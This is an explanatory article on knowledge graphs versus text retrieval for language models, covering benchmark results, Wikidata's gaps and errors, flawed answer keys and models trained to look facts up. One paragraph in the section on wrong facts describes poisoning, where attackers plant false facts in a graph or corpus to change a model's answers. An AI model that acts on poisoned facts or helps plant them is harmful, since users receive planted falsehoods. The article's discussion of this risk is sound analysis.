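| No retrieval | 40.2% | 31.4% | 15.8% | 42.1% | |
| Text search | 58.6% | 43.0% | 29.6% | 61.7% | |
| LightRAG | 59.5% | 39.0% | 28.6% | 54.4% | 4,933 s |
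| HippoRAG2 | 64.3% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 60.8% | 1,147 s |
| LinearRAG | 66.5% | 63.7% | 37.0% | 63.7% | 250 s |

These results come from LinearRAG's own developers, and its lead over text on the medical questions is only 2 points. Still, the system that did best on all four sets contains no triples. Linking passages that share a name seems to be what helps on multi-hop questions, and the model can read the relationship between the names in the text itself.

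### What the graph costs

Extraction takes a lot of time and computation because a language model has to read the whole collection. Han and colleagues took 135 seconds to index the MultiHop-RAG articles for text search and 5,560 seconds to index them for GraphRAG. On a set of very long documents, HippoRAG2 used 221 million tokens in total and text search used 33 million. The costs differ by more than the token counts do, because nearly all of the tokens for text search went through a cheap embedding model, which turns text into vectors, while most of HippoRAG2's went through a language model.

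Once the graph exists, the computation needed per question depends on the design. Xiang and colleagues report average prompts of about 900 tokens for text search and 1,000 for HippoRAG2. Microsoft's global search needed at least 40,000 on the hardest tasks, though another figure in the same paper is about 330,000. LinearRAG avoids most of this computation because it finds names with a small conventional program and doesn't call a language model until it answers.

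### Can repeated search replace the graph?

A model that can search several times can get from Einstein to Berlin without a graph, by looking up his birthplace and then searching for the capital of Germany. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes graphs unnecessary in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model either text search or one of five graph methods, and let it search once or repeatedly. In the table, Search-o1 lets the model search whenever it needs a fact while reasoning, GraphSearch first splits the question into smaller ones, and the last row covers models trained by reinforcement learning to search. An answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer, and the scores are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

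| Way of searching | Text | Best graph method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 |
| Trained to search | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that repeated search narrows the gap between graph and text sources, but their results support this only weakly. The gap widened with GraphSearch, the most accurate approach, because splitting up the question helped graph search more than it helped text search. On simpler questions, the two sources differed by only a few points.

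The gaps of 20 to 30 points on multi-hop questions are probably much too large, because the text baseline was weak. With one search, it answered 19% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Zhuang and colleagues measured 56% for plain text search on the same benchmark with a similar scoring rule and GPT-4o-mini, and Han and colleagues got an F1 of 60 from a model about as small as the one here. One likely reason for the low score is that Fan and colleagues' text search covered a complete 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where the right passages are harder to find among millions of others. Searching a graph built from a smaller collection would have been much easier. The comparison also sets one text method against whichever of five graph methods did best on each benchmark.

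A stronger model may need the graph less. When Fan and colleagues moved from a 3-billion to a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, the average gap between graph and text on four sets of questions fell from 14.7 to 9.8 points. With models not trained to search, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the gap only from 7.8 to 7.2, and on MuSiQue it grew. The models that answered questions in these four comparisons were all far weaker than the leading models of 2026, which plan searches and ignore irrelevant text much better. Both skills should narrow the remaining gap, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

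### Large gains over no search at all

Some of the most impressive figures for knowledge graphs come from studies that didn't compare them with plain text. Alsayyed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 32B tools for finding entries in Wikidata, reading their properties and running SPARQL queries. They tested it on 80 multi-hop questions, which an AI model had written and the researchers had corrected. A language model rated 75% of the answers as factual, compared with 38.75% when Qwen received only the question. With two other automatic graders, the figures were 77.5% against 38.75% and 60% against 32.5%.

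A difference of 36 points is too large to be chance, even with 80 questions, but it may not be due to Wikidata. The grounded system reasoned and used tools over several rounds. It could also read the first 8,000 words of an entity's Wikipedia article, and Wikipedia was the main source of the reference answers. To isolate Wikidata's contribution, Alsayyed and colleagues would have needed a third system that worked the same way with Wikipedia alone. In a separate check, the retrieved material fully supported only 54 of 79 grounded answers, so some of the correct answers may have come from the model's memory.

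A biomedical comparison used newer models and found much smaller gains. Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, asked five models 150 questions about drugs, brain regions and mental processes. Each model answered once from memory and once by writing a query for one or more of five knowledge graphs. The paper gives exact-match scores for three levels of difficulty, and weighting them by the number of questions gives these overall results:

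| Model | From memory | With queries | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 90% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 74% | 78% | 4 |
| BioGPT | 52% | 56% | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 64% | 65% | 1 |
| Qwen | 63% | 63% | 1 |

GPT-5.1 gained the most, probably because it wrote the best queries. 91% of them returned the same result as the reference query, compared with 63–72% for the three weakest models. On the hardest questions, Llama 3 and Qwen did 2 points worse with the graphs than without them.

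Sarabadani and colleagues also conclude that the graphs substantially reduced hallucination, but they publish hallucination rates only for answers from memory, which range from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT. They count any claim missing from the graphs as a hallucination. This favors the graphs, because a true statement from the model's memory can count as a hallucination, while an answer read from the graphs almost never will. The reference answers also come from the same graphs. Some of the scores are impossible for a single run, since 95% of 50 simple questions would be 47.5 right answers. The results are therefore shaky evidence, but even on a test that favors graphs, the gains are far below the 36 points in the smaller study.

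### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers mostly test knowledge-graph systems on public question sets, and many of the reference answers are wrong. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 of these sets by hand and judged only 57% correct on average. The figure was lower for the two most popular sets, at 52% for WebQuestionsSP and 49% for ComplexWebQuestions, which builds on it. About 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 used one or both.

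The errors take several forms:

- **Wrong kind of answer.** For where Andy Murray started playing tennis, the key has 2005.
- **Outdated answer.** For the current president of Peru, it has Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- **Missing answer.** *Enhancing Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs through Evidence Pattern Retrieval* (2024) reports that its system lost credit for saying that Egyptians speak Egyptian Arabic.
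- **Garbled question.** *KG-RAG* (2024) quotes one that asks who led France "from 1079 until 2012". The expected answer is Nicolas Sarkozy.

These errors favor systems that use Freebase, because both popular question sets take their answers from it and it has not changed since 2016. A system that looks up the president of Peru in Freebase will find Humala and be marked correct, while one that searches the web will be marked wrong for naming the current president. A comparison on these questions can therefore make a graph look better than text where the graph's facts are out of date.

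Systems may also learn to reproduce the faults. *Reward on Path* (2026) describes a system that matched the answer key perfectly on about 70% of the WebQuestionsSP test questions. If only 52% of the questions are sound, the system must have matched the key on faulty questions that make up at least 18% of the test. (The audit covered only 100 questions from this set, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower.) The paper sorts the other 30% into two kinds of system error and has no category for a wrong key. New systems often beat the previous one by only 2 or 3 points on such a benchmark, and with so many faulty questions, a gain that small is weak evidence of progress.

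To get cleaner questions, Zhang and colleagues generated a new set from Wikidata, called KGQAGen-10k. Their software starts with an important topic and collects surrounding facts until GPT-4.1 judges that they support a question at least two links deep. GPT-4.1 then writes the question, the answer and a SPARQL query, and the software keeps the question only if the query returns the same answer. This left 10,787 questions, and a manual check of 300 found 96% correct. The accuracy figures below accept answers that differ from the key only in wording:

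| Model | Source of facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Memory | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Memory | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | Think-on-Graph | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | The right triples, supplied in the prompt | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Memory | 12.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | The right triples, supplied in the prompt | 73.8% |

Traversing the graph added less than 6 points to GPT-4o's score, even though Wikidata contained every answer. Switching to GPT-4.1 achieved half of that gain. Supplying the right triples added 31 points, and with them a small model from 2023 easily beat GPT-4.1 with no outside source. The graph's facts were therefore very useful to any model that received them, but the systems of 2025 mostly failed to find them.

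## What happens when the knowledge base is incomplete or wrong?

A correct query returns a wrong answer if the database holds a wrong fact, and it returns nothing if the fact is missing. Wikidata has many gaps, which are uneven across genders and regions. It is much less clear how many of its facts are wrong. In one experiment, deleting the facts closest to the answer lowered F1 by 10 to 21 points in systems that relied on a graph, while other deletions did less harm and sometimes helped.

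### What an empty result means

Suppose a manager searches a company's payroll database for employees who were on parental leave in March and gets no results. The database has to list all leave because the company uses it to pay people, so the empty result means that nobody was on parental leave that month. If someone searches Wikidata for the children of a 19th-century singer and gets no results, the singer may have had no children, or no volunteer may have entered them.

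The manager can treat anything missing from the database as false, which is a *closed-world* reading, but Wikidata needs an *open-world* reading, in which anything missing is unknown. Its query language, SPARQL, does not enforce this reading. If a user asks for all singers without children, a typical query returns every singer for whom the graph lists no child. A model that then writes "she had no children" about one of them has made an unsupported claim, even though the query ran as written. Editors can prevent this by entering "no value" for a property, but only where they know there is none.

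Researchers who look for patterns in graphs often use a compromise, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, describe. If the graph lists at least one sibling for a person, the software assumes that it lists them all. If it lists none, the software treats the person's siblings as unknown. Take the rule that two children of the same parent are siblings, and suppose it predicts 100 sibling links:

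- The graph contains 40 of them.
- Another 20 concern people for whom the graph lists only other siblings.
- The remaining 40 concern people with no listed siblings.

On a closed-world reading, the rule is right 40% of the time (40 of 100). Under the compromise, which leaves out the last group of 40, it is right 67% of the time (40 of 60).

The compromise works well for birthplaces, since a person has only one, but less well for books. Xu and colleagues found that Wikidata's "notable work" property often lists only some of an author's books, so their reference queries search for books that list the person as author.

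### How much is missing, and about whom

When Xu and colleagues moved their question set from Freebase to Wikidata, they dropped 9% of the questions, partly because Wikidata lacked the facts. That figure probably understates the gaps, since the original set had already left out questions that Freebase couldn't answer.

Knowledge bases often lack even basic facts about people. In *Lost and Found*, Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) counted the most common properties of people in a full copy of Wikidata. The copy recorded a gender about 9.8 million times but a date of birth only about 7 million times, so more than a quarter of the people with a recorded gender had no date of birth.

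They also checked names from 19th-century music periodicals and found no Wikidata item for 27% of the men and 55% of the women. (The article's text calls these figures men's and women's shares of the missing people, but then they would add up to 100%.) Editors can close only part of this gap. Some of the women appear in the periodicals only under names like "Miss Orton", and when the researchers searched the periodicals and the web for 113 of the missing people, they found a reliable date of birth for only 15%.

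In the dataset that Shen and colleagues built from Wikidata as of November 2025, 77% of the people with a recorded gender were male. Of the subjects with a location, 52% were in Europe or North America and 8% were in South Asia, which has about a quarter of the world's population.

Entries also differ in depth. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) scored Wikidata's entries on six features, including how specific their facts are and how many qualifiers, references and languages they have. Among oil paintings, 48% of the Brazilian entries fell into a group of thin, basic entries, compared with none of the French ones. The researchers don't attribute this only to biased editors, because the sources available to editors differ too. A question-answering system that uses Wikidata will often have less information about a Brazilian painting than a French one, and an average score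 over all paintings will hide the difference.

Wikidata stores facts independently of language, but the text that could confirm them is written in particular languages. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, Shen and colleagues' software found at least one matching passage for 79% of facts in the best-covered languages and 36% in the least-covered ones.

### Wrong, outdated and misfiled facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 paper, estimates the size of language models from how many obscure facts they can recall, which requires an accurate answer key. An audit of 557 questions drawn from Wikidata found several kinds of error in its less-visited entries. Wikidata dated the founding of Makran Medical College to 2015, while Wikipedia gave 2017. Wikidata also credited Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it, and still listed Los Gatos as the headquarters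 of the streaming company Roku, which had moved to San Jose in 2019.

Some types of fact were accurate in the auditors' checks. For example, every river mouth they checked against the web was right. But they made only about 120 web checks in total, spread over many types of fact, which is far too few to estimate an error rate for Wikidata as a whole.

Misfiled entries can make a query return wrong results even when each fact about the subject is true. Many queries retrieve everything in a class or any of its subclasses, so they depend on the class hierarchy. Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, examined Wikidata's class hierarchy as it stood on May 9, 2026. A chain of subclass links led from "film" up to "condition", partly because someone had filed video works under video recording, which is a technique. A query for all conditions would therefore have returned films. Of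 Wikidata's 4.2 million classes, 93% had no members. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, also confirmed classification errors and overly general subclass links in several subject areas.

About 6 million facts in Wikidata broke its own rules on what kind of thing a property can describe. Many of these facts are true but broke the rules because the rules are incomplete. For example, the software flagged the fact that Max, a dog, is known for the film *The Mask*, because the rule for "notable work" did not allow for an individual animal.

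Rules of this kind also miss errors. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) ran similar checks on about 600,000 DBpedia triples. The checks caught errors such as a triple that gave a man's occupation as Baghdad. But for the 1,000 topics that Wikipedia's editors consider most essential, only 13% of triples passed on average across subject areas, and 14% failed. The checks could not assess the rest because DBpedia did not define the types involved. A triple that passes can still be false, because a check that accepts Baghdad as a birthplace would also accept Cairo.

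Anyone can edit Wikidata, so some of its errors are deliberate. Volunteers revert the vandalism they notice, but there seems to be no good recent estimate of how much survives. Software that works from a downloaded copy also keeps any false entry that was live on the day of the download.

An attacker may plant false facts to change a model's answers, which researchers call *poisoning*. *RAG Safety* (2025) explores such attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, and *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one aimed at graph-based retrieval. A company database that only trusted staff can edit is fairly well protected, but a graph that software extracts from documents is more exposed because anyone who can add a document can add triples. Extraction may also remove the odd wording or dubious setting that would have made a reader suspicious of the original page.

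### What deleting facts does to accuracy

Researchers measure the effect of gaps by deleting facts from a graph and asking the same questions again. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) ran an early version of this test with GPT-3.5. With 40% of the key facts at risk of deletion, Think-on-Graph, which follows links from one entity to the next, did worse than GPT-3.5 with no graph.

*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On 300 questions from WebQuestionsSP, the model answered 40% correctly from memory and about 20% with Think-on-Graph. Think-on-Graph's score was the same at deletion rates of 20% and 40%, so missing facts probably explain little of the shortfall. A model this small may be bad at choosing which links to follow.

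*MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement because it compares each system with itself. It uses 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, the set that Zhang and colleagues generated from Wikidata. Each question comes with a small group of supporting facts, and the researchers gave the 13 systems only those facts instead of the whole graph. They then removed about 30% of the facts, either at random or starting with those closest to the answer. The table shows five of the systems. ReaRev is a small network trained on graph questions, and the two graph methods use the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

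| System | F1 with all facts | Points lost, random deletion | Points lost, deletion near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0 | 6.7 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 19.8 |
| ReaRev | 80.8 | 4.5 | 11.9 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 11.4 |

Across the 13 systems, random deletion lowered scores by 1.9 to 12.1 points, and deletion near the answer lowered them by 10.3 to 21.3. Removing facts about the question's subject that did not involve the answer often made little difference. It raised one older network's score by 24 points, presumably because those facts had been a distraction.

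For the four plain language models in the test, deleting facts near the answer lowered scores by an average of 30 points on questions with several answers and 14 points on those with a single answer. This complicates the case for databases, because a query has its clearest advantage over a model's memory when the answer is a long list.

These losses may understate how much the systems depend on the graph, because a model can answer from memory when a fact is gone. Deletion can also make a question impossible to answer, in which case a lower score is weak evidence about the system. Zhou and colleagues designed a test that avoids both problems. They deleted only facts that follow from others still in the graph. For example, a graph without the fact that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother may still record that they have the same father. They also replaced names with random numbers so that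 the models couldn't rely on memory.

All six systems became worse at finding answers when the direct evidence for them was missing. Under more lenient scoring, the share of questions with a correct answer fell from 70% to 63% for RoG, which had trained on graph questions, and from 58% to 45% for Plan-on-Graph, which had not. The remaining facts were usually sufficient, since GPT-4o answered 90–94% of the questions when the researchers gave it those facts and the rule that connects them. In about 70% of the failures, the system had not retrieved the facts it needed. The systems ran on models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so newer models may well do better.

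Later systems try to work around the gaps. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) uses evidence from the graph to recover missing reasoning paths, and its advantage grows as the graph gets sparser. The system in *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) searches the web more often as more facts are deleted from the graph. It outperformed Generate-on-Graph, which relies on the model's memory, at every level of deletion.

### Can language models fill the gaps?

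Generate-on-Graph lets the model write the missing triples. Kang and colleagues compared the model's triples with the ones they had deleted from the graph. At the 40% deletion rate, only 13.5% of the model's triples matched a deleted one on WebQuestionsSP, and 2.6% did on the harder ComplexWebQuestions. The rest were not necessarily false, because a true fact would not match if it was worded differently or had never been in the graph.

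Generate-on-Graph still answered 64% of the WebQuestionsSP questions correctly, but the new triples contributed very little to that score. When Kang and colleagues added a filter that rejected 77–89% of them, accuracy fell by at most 2 points. The facts already in the graph were enough for most of the right answers, and the model produced many of the others directly from memory. Saving the new triples to the graph would have exposed later queries to any false ones.

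One safeguard is to accept a new triple only if some text supports it, but this will keep out many true facts along with the false ones. Kang and colleagues built a system that does this, and 15–21% of its additions matched deleted triples, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But 24–50% of the triples it rejected were correct. Even after a search of all 6,040 Wikipedia articles in the collection, 76–96% of the correct additions had no single passage that stated them. A wider search, or one that combined several passages, might support more.

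Graciotti and colleagues had six language models use passages from the old periodicals to draft Wikidata entries for the people who had none. The models were accurate on gender and family name, fairly good on occupation and citizenship, and poor on date of birth. This fits the statistics of rare facts, since a model can infer gender from a title like "Miss" but cannot infer a date of birth in the same way.

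Peng and colleagues used models to repair the class hierarchy instead of adding facts. For each subclass link, three models judged whether the first class belongs under the second and whether the second belongs under the first, and the majority decided whether to keep, merge, reverse or cut the link. This and some simpler filters reduced the number of classes from 4.2 million to 35,000 and kept 93% of the facts under consideration. The result matched or beat Wikidata on most of the tasks they tried, such as classification, but they did not report how often the models' decisions were right. The models also judged each link separately, so a chain of plausible links can still lead to an absurd conclusion, such as that a book is a kind of state, which the cleaned hierarchy indirectly implies.

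A wrong triple can mislead everyone who queries the graph, whereas a wrong answer in a chat misleads one user. The triple may also end up in the training data of later models, which would then seem to confirm it. WikiSP labeled GPT-3's answers as guesses, but a triple has no such label unless whoever adds it records that a model wrote it.

### What doesn't fit in a triple

One question in Zhou and colleagues' test asks for the spouse of the actor Ian Holm, and the expected answer is Penelope Wilton. The two divorced in 2002, and Holm later remarried. The triple behind that answer was true when someone wrote it, but its format doesn't include dates.

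Wikidata can store a statement's dates as qualifiers, as it does for Biden's presidency, and 36% of the statements that Shen and colleagues collected have at least one qualifier. However, Wikidata also provides a direct link from an item to the value. Queries that use this link are shorter but don't return the qualifiers, so a model that writes such a query won't get the dates.

Disputed claims are harder to handle. The audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that Wikidata gave a single answer for Cape Plaka in Crimea and for Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands, both in territory that more than one country claims. Editors could enter every claim and use a qualifier to name who disputes it. But if they rank one claim as preferred, the direct link returns only that claim, so the user doesn't see the dispute.

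Causes and degrees are even harder to express as triples. The triple (smoking, has effect, lung cancer) is true, but most smokers never develop the disease, and the risk depends on how much and how long they smoke. A qualifier could give the risk as a number, but a reader would also need to know which smokers it describes and whom the study compared them with. Editors would have to agree on a property for each of these details and fill it in consistently before anyone could query them.

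Another remedy is to keep the original text with the triple. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restores the text behind each triple and adds missing facts needed to answer the question. The paper reports a 29.1% improvement in exact match over the best competing graph systems on five question sets, though that figure combines the effects of both changes. Attached text can express doubt, cause and degree, but a database can't filter or count by the meaning of a paragraph, so the model has to interpret the text and can misread it.

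## Can facts be kept out of the weights altogether?

Most of the systems described so far connect a database to a model that has already memorized many facts, so the model can still answer from memory instead of the database. A more thorough design trains a model from the start to look up specific facts instead of memorizing them. This works fairly well in small models. It doubles or triples the share of supported statements in the biographies they write, and removing a fact from the database takes no retraining. But the models still memorize some facts, and the largest one built this way has only 382 million parameters.

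### How to train a model to look things up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A sentence about Napoleon's birth relies on the general knowledge that people are born at a certain time and place, which belongs in the weights because it is useful in countless other sentences. The exact date and town are useful only in sentences about Napoleon, so they can go in a database. The researchers later renamed the design the *limited memory language model*, or LMLM.

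The first step is to extract specific facts from the training text. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample of passages, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from these examples to do the same for about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A filter removed the 10% of GPT-4o's lookups that were hardest to predict from the preceding text, since a model writing from left to right would have no basis for making them. The result was a database of 54.6 million triples.

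This database is structured like a knowledge graph but has no fixed vocabulary. It contains 8.5 million different relationship names, whereas only a few thousand Wikidata properties matter for ordinary questions. It can supply one person's birthplace, but it would be a poor source for a list of everyone born in Ajaccio, because the same relationship may have different names in different entries.

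The second step writes a lookup into the training text just before each fact. In simplified notation, an annotated sentence looks like this:

```
Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.
```

The third step is the important one. Ordinary training rewards the model for predicting every token in the text, but LMLM training leaves out the returned values:

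loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), over all tokens except the returned values

| Part of the sentence | Does training reward predicting it? |
|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| look up: Napoleon, Birth Date | Yes |
| → August 15, 1769 (returned value) | No |
| August 15, 1769 (in the sentence itself) | Yes, but the model can copy it |

Without this mask, training would push the model to memorize the date so that it could predict it straight after the query. Because of the mask, the model instead improves its score by requesting the right fact and then copying the answer.

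Whenever the text requires a fact, the finished model writes a query. Software turns the query into a vector, finds the most similar database entry and inserts its value, and the model continues from there. If no entry is similar enough, the software inserts "unknown".

### What lookup did for small models

Zhao and colleagues trained four sizes of LMLM, from 124 million to 382 million parameters, and a standard model of each size on the same text without lookups. They first measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. LMLM's perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text was about 2 points lower on average than the standard models', even when LMLM had to write its own queries.

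The next test, FActScore, measured the share of statements in generated biographies that were supported by a reference source. In another, T-REx, models completed short factual statements.

| Model | Parameters | Biographies | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| LMLM, database switched off | 382 million | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% |
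| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% |

The first two rows are the fair comparison because those models differ only in the lookups. LMLM also nearly matched Llama 2, a model 18 times its size, but this is weaker evidence because part of Llama 2's low score reflects a failure to do the task. When asked for a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, for example, Llama 2 continued the prompt as a story about a swordsman.

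LMLM's biography of Itakura shows why two-thirds of its statements still lacked support. LMLM looked up his position and date of birth and copied them correctly, while the standard model described him as a pop album. But when LMLM queried the database for the year he joined his club, it returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and LMLM then wrote "2013", which the lookup didn't support.

Ordinary text search also worked well. Zhao and colleagues gave a standard 355-million-parameter model four Wikipedia passages with each prompt. It scored 20.1% on biographies, compared with 23.9% for an LMLM of the same size, but 75.8% on T-REx, compared with 58.7% for the LMLM. Many T-REx statements probably appear almost word for word in Wikipedia, which makes them easy to find with text search.

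### Queries without words

A written query such as "Ko Itakura, Joined Club Year" can easily miss its target, and a triple can hold only some kinds of fact. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) addressed both problems by letting the model search without writing a query. When the model needs a fact, it produces a single marker. The query is the network's *hidden state*, the vector it has computed at that position. Each entry in the store pairs a vector with a short piece of text and is linked to its source document. Software inserts the text whose vector is closest to the query.

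The masked loss stays the same, but training must also teach the model to produce useful vectors. Software therefore pairs each marked fact with a question, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and the same network turns the question into a vector. Training pulls the hidden state just before the fact toward the vector for its own question and pushes it away from the vectors for other questions. The trained model then processes the whole corpus to build the store. Wikipedia alone yielded about 240 million entries, compared with about 145 million for an improved version of the 2025 method.

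The table shows results for models with 360 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. TriviaQA covers general trivia, the PopQA questions concern rarely viewed subjects, and SimpleQA Verified is the closed-book test described earlier. The fourth row is for a variant that writes its queries as ordinary questions.

| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified |
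|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% |
| Standard model with text search | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% |
| Variant with written questions | 15.4% | 43.2% | 7.5% |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% |
| Co-LMLM with text search | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% |

Co-LMLM beat text search on two of the three sets, though the text search was a basic keyword search of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Using both together gave the best results on all three.

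Feldman and colleagues point out that a score of 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is about the same as GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Those two models answered from memory, so the comparison shows how much a large store helps with obscure facts, not that a tiny model rivals them in general.

Most of the remaining errors came from the search itself. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, Co-LMLM got 45 wrong:

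- In 32 cases, it retrieved the wrong fact.
- In 12, it never looked up the fact it needed. Asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter.
- In one, it retrieved the right fact and failed to use it.

Forcing the model to search before it answered raised its score on SimpleQA Verified to 27.6%. On the full PopQA set, forced searches corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

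A person can read the text that a lookup returns and trace it to a source document, but can't read the query, which is a list of numbers. When the researchers asked who wrote *Rage*, the store returned Bob Woodward, while the answer key had Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books have that title, and a reader can't tell from the numbers whether the query was for a different book or the search found a poor match.

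The variant with written questions keeps both halves readable, but it scored 7 to 21 points lower than Co-LMLM and took about 13 times as long to form each query. Feldman and colleagues attribute Co-LMLM's advantage partly to the hidden state, which can draw on everything the model has written so far. Larger models write better questions, so the gap might shrink with scale.

Another drawback of vector queries is that the store works only with the model that built it. Further training changes the model's hidden states, so the stored vectors may no longer match its queries. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. Wikidata's identifiers, by contrast, work with any model that can write a query.

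### How many facts fit in the weights?

The theoretical case for lookup is a counting argument. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical database that gives four facts about each person: birthplace (7 possible values), date of birth (16,800), address (213) and occupation (100). If every combination is possible, one person's record can take about 2.5 billion forms, so specifying the right one takes about 31 bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question.

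A network with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) different settings. Each setting gives one fixed set of answers, so two different databases require two different settings. A network that can learn any possible database must therefore have at least as many settings as there are databases. Taking logarithms of both numbers gives

*P* ≥ number of people × bits per person / *b*

The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts. In practice, a parameter stores far fewer bits of information than it occupies in memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites estimates of about 2 bits per parameter under ideal training, and up to 3.6. At 2 bits, the imaginary database needs about 4 parameters per fact. Houliston and colleagues trained very small transformers on such databases, and the models needed about 8 parameters per fact to recall 95% of the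 facts.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharper limit for the simplest kind of memory, a single square matrix that links each input to one output. For a large *d* × *d* matrix, the maximum number of links *p* satisfies *p* log *p* = *d*²/2. A matrix with a million weights can store about 46,000 links, or roughly 0.7 bits per weight.

For lookup, Houliston and colleagues prove the opposite result by describing a network of at most eight layers that can query a database. The network identifies the requested attribute from the wording of the question, writes the start of the query, copies the person's name from the question, and then copies the value the database returns into the answer. None of these steps depends on how many people the database covers, so the same network works for a thousand people or a billion. Its size grows only with the number of attributes.

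The facts still take up space, but in the database instead of the network. The proof also assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that the database has the right answer and that the name in the question exactly matches the one in the database. These assumptions remove the need to choose an entity and a property, which is where Wikidata systems make most of their mistakes. The proof also doesn't show that training will find such a network. In the experiments, models with a lookup tool still memorized their database when it held fewer than about 1,000 facts, and they did badly when given a new one. With more facts, they learned to query any database, and the number of parameters they needed stopped growing.

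Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) give a related bound in *T1* for models that check whether a sum such as *a* + *b* = *c* is correct. If *a* and *b* can each take *M* values, there are on the order of *M*³ statements to check. They apply an earlier theorem that, on certain tasks, any learner with nearly the lowest possible error must retain information in proportion to the number of training examples, and conclude that the weights must store on the order of *M*³ bits. A model that sends the sum to a calculator can ignore the training examples, so its weights need to store none of these bits.

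Addition is an odd choice, because a small circuit that adds numbers would also answer perfectly without storing any examples. The bound makes sense only for a learner that has to treat each sum as a separate fact, an assumption that fits birthdays better than arithmetic. The paper calls the setting idealized.

How much these limits matter depends on the size of the model. Suppose the value in each of the 1.7 billion Wikidata statements in Shen and colleagues' dataset could be any of Wikidata's 123 million entities. Each value would take about 27 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter they would all fit in about 23 billion parameters. This is a rough estimate, and real models do worse because they also need parameters for language and reasoning, and because many facts appear only a few times in their training data. But the estimate suggests that the largest models have room for most of the facts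 in a general knowledge graph.

Calderon and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the Wikipedia facts they tested at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion, whereas the leading models of 2025 encoded nearly all of them. Larger models mainly extend recall to less common topics, according to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026). Limited capacity is therefore a good reason to connect a small model, such as one that runs on a phone, to a database. For a leading model, the stronger reasons are that recall can fail and that facts change.

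### Deleting a fact from a database and from the weights

Training a model further to change what it knows tends to affect more than the intended facts. In a 2026 talk with the same title as the paper by Houliston and colleagues, Odonnat presented tests on six models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The team trained each model either to memorize up to 50,000 new facts or to look them up. Memorizing lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and changed how they wrote in general. Learning to use the lookup tool had little effect on either and took far fewer training steps than memorizing.

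New facts also interfere with one another when they share parameters. *User as Engram* (2026) tested a table of extra parameters that stores facts about individual users. When all the facts shared the table, the model recalled 68% of 100 facts but only 35% of 1,000. When each fact had its own rows, much as in a database, recall stayed at 98% or higher in the best models.

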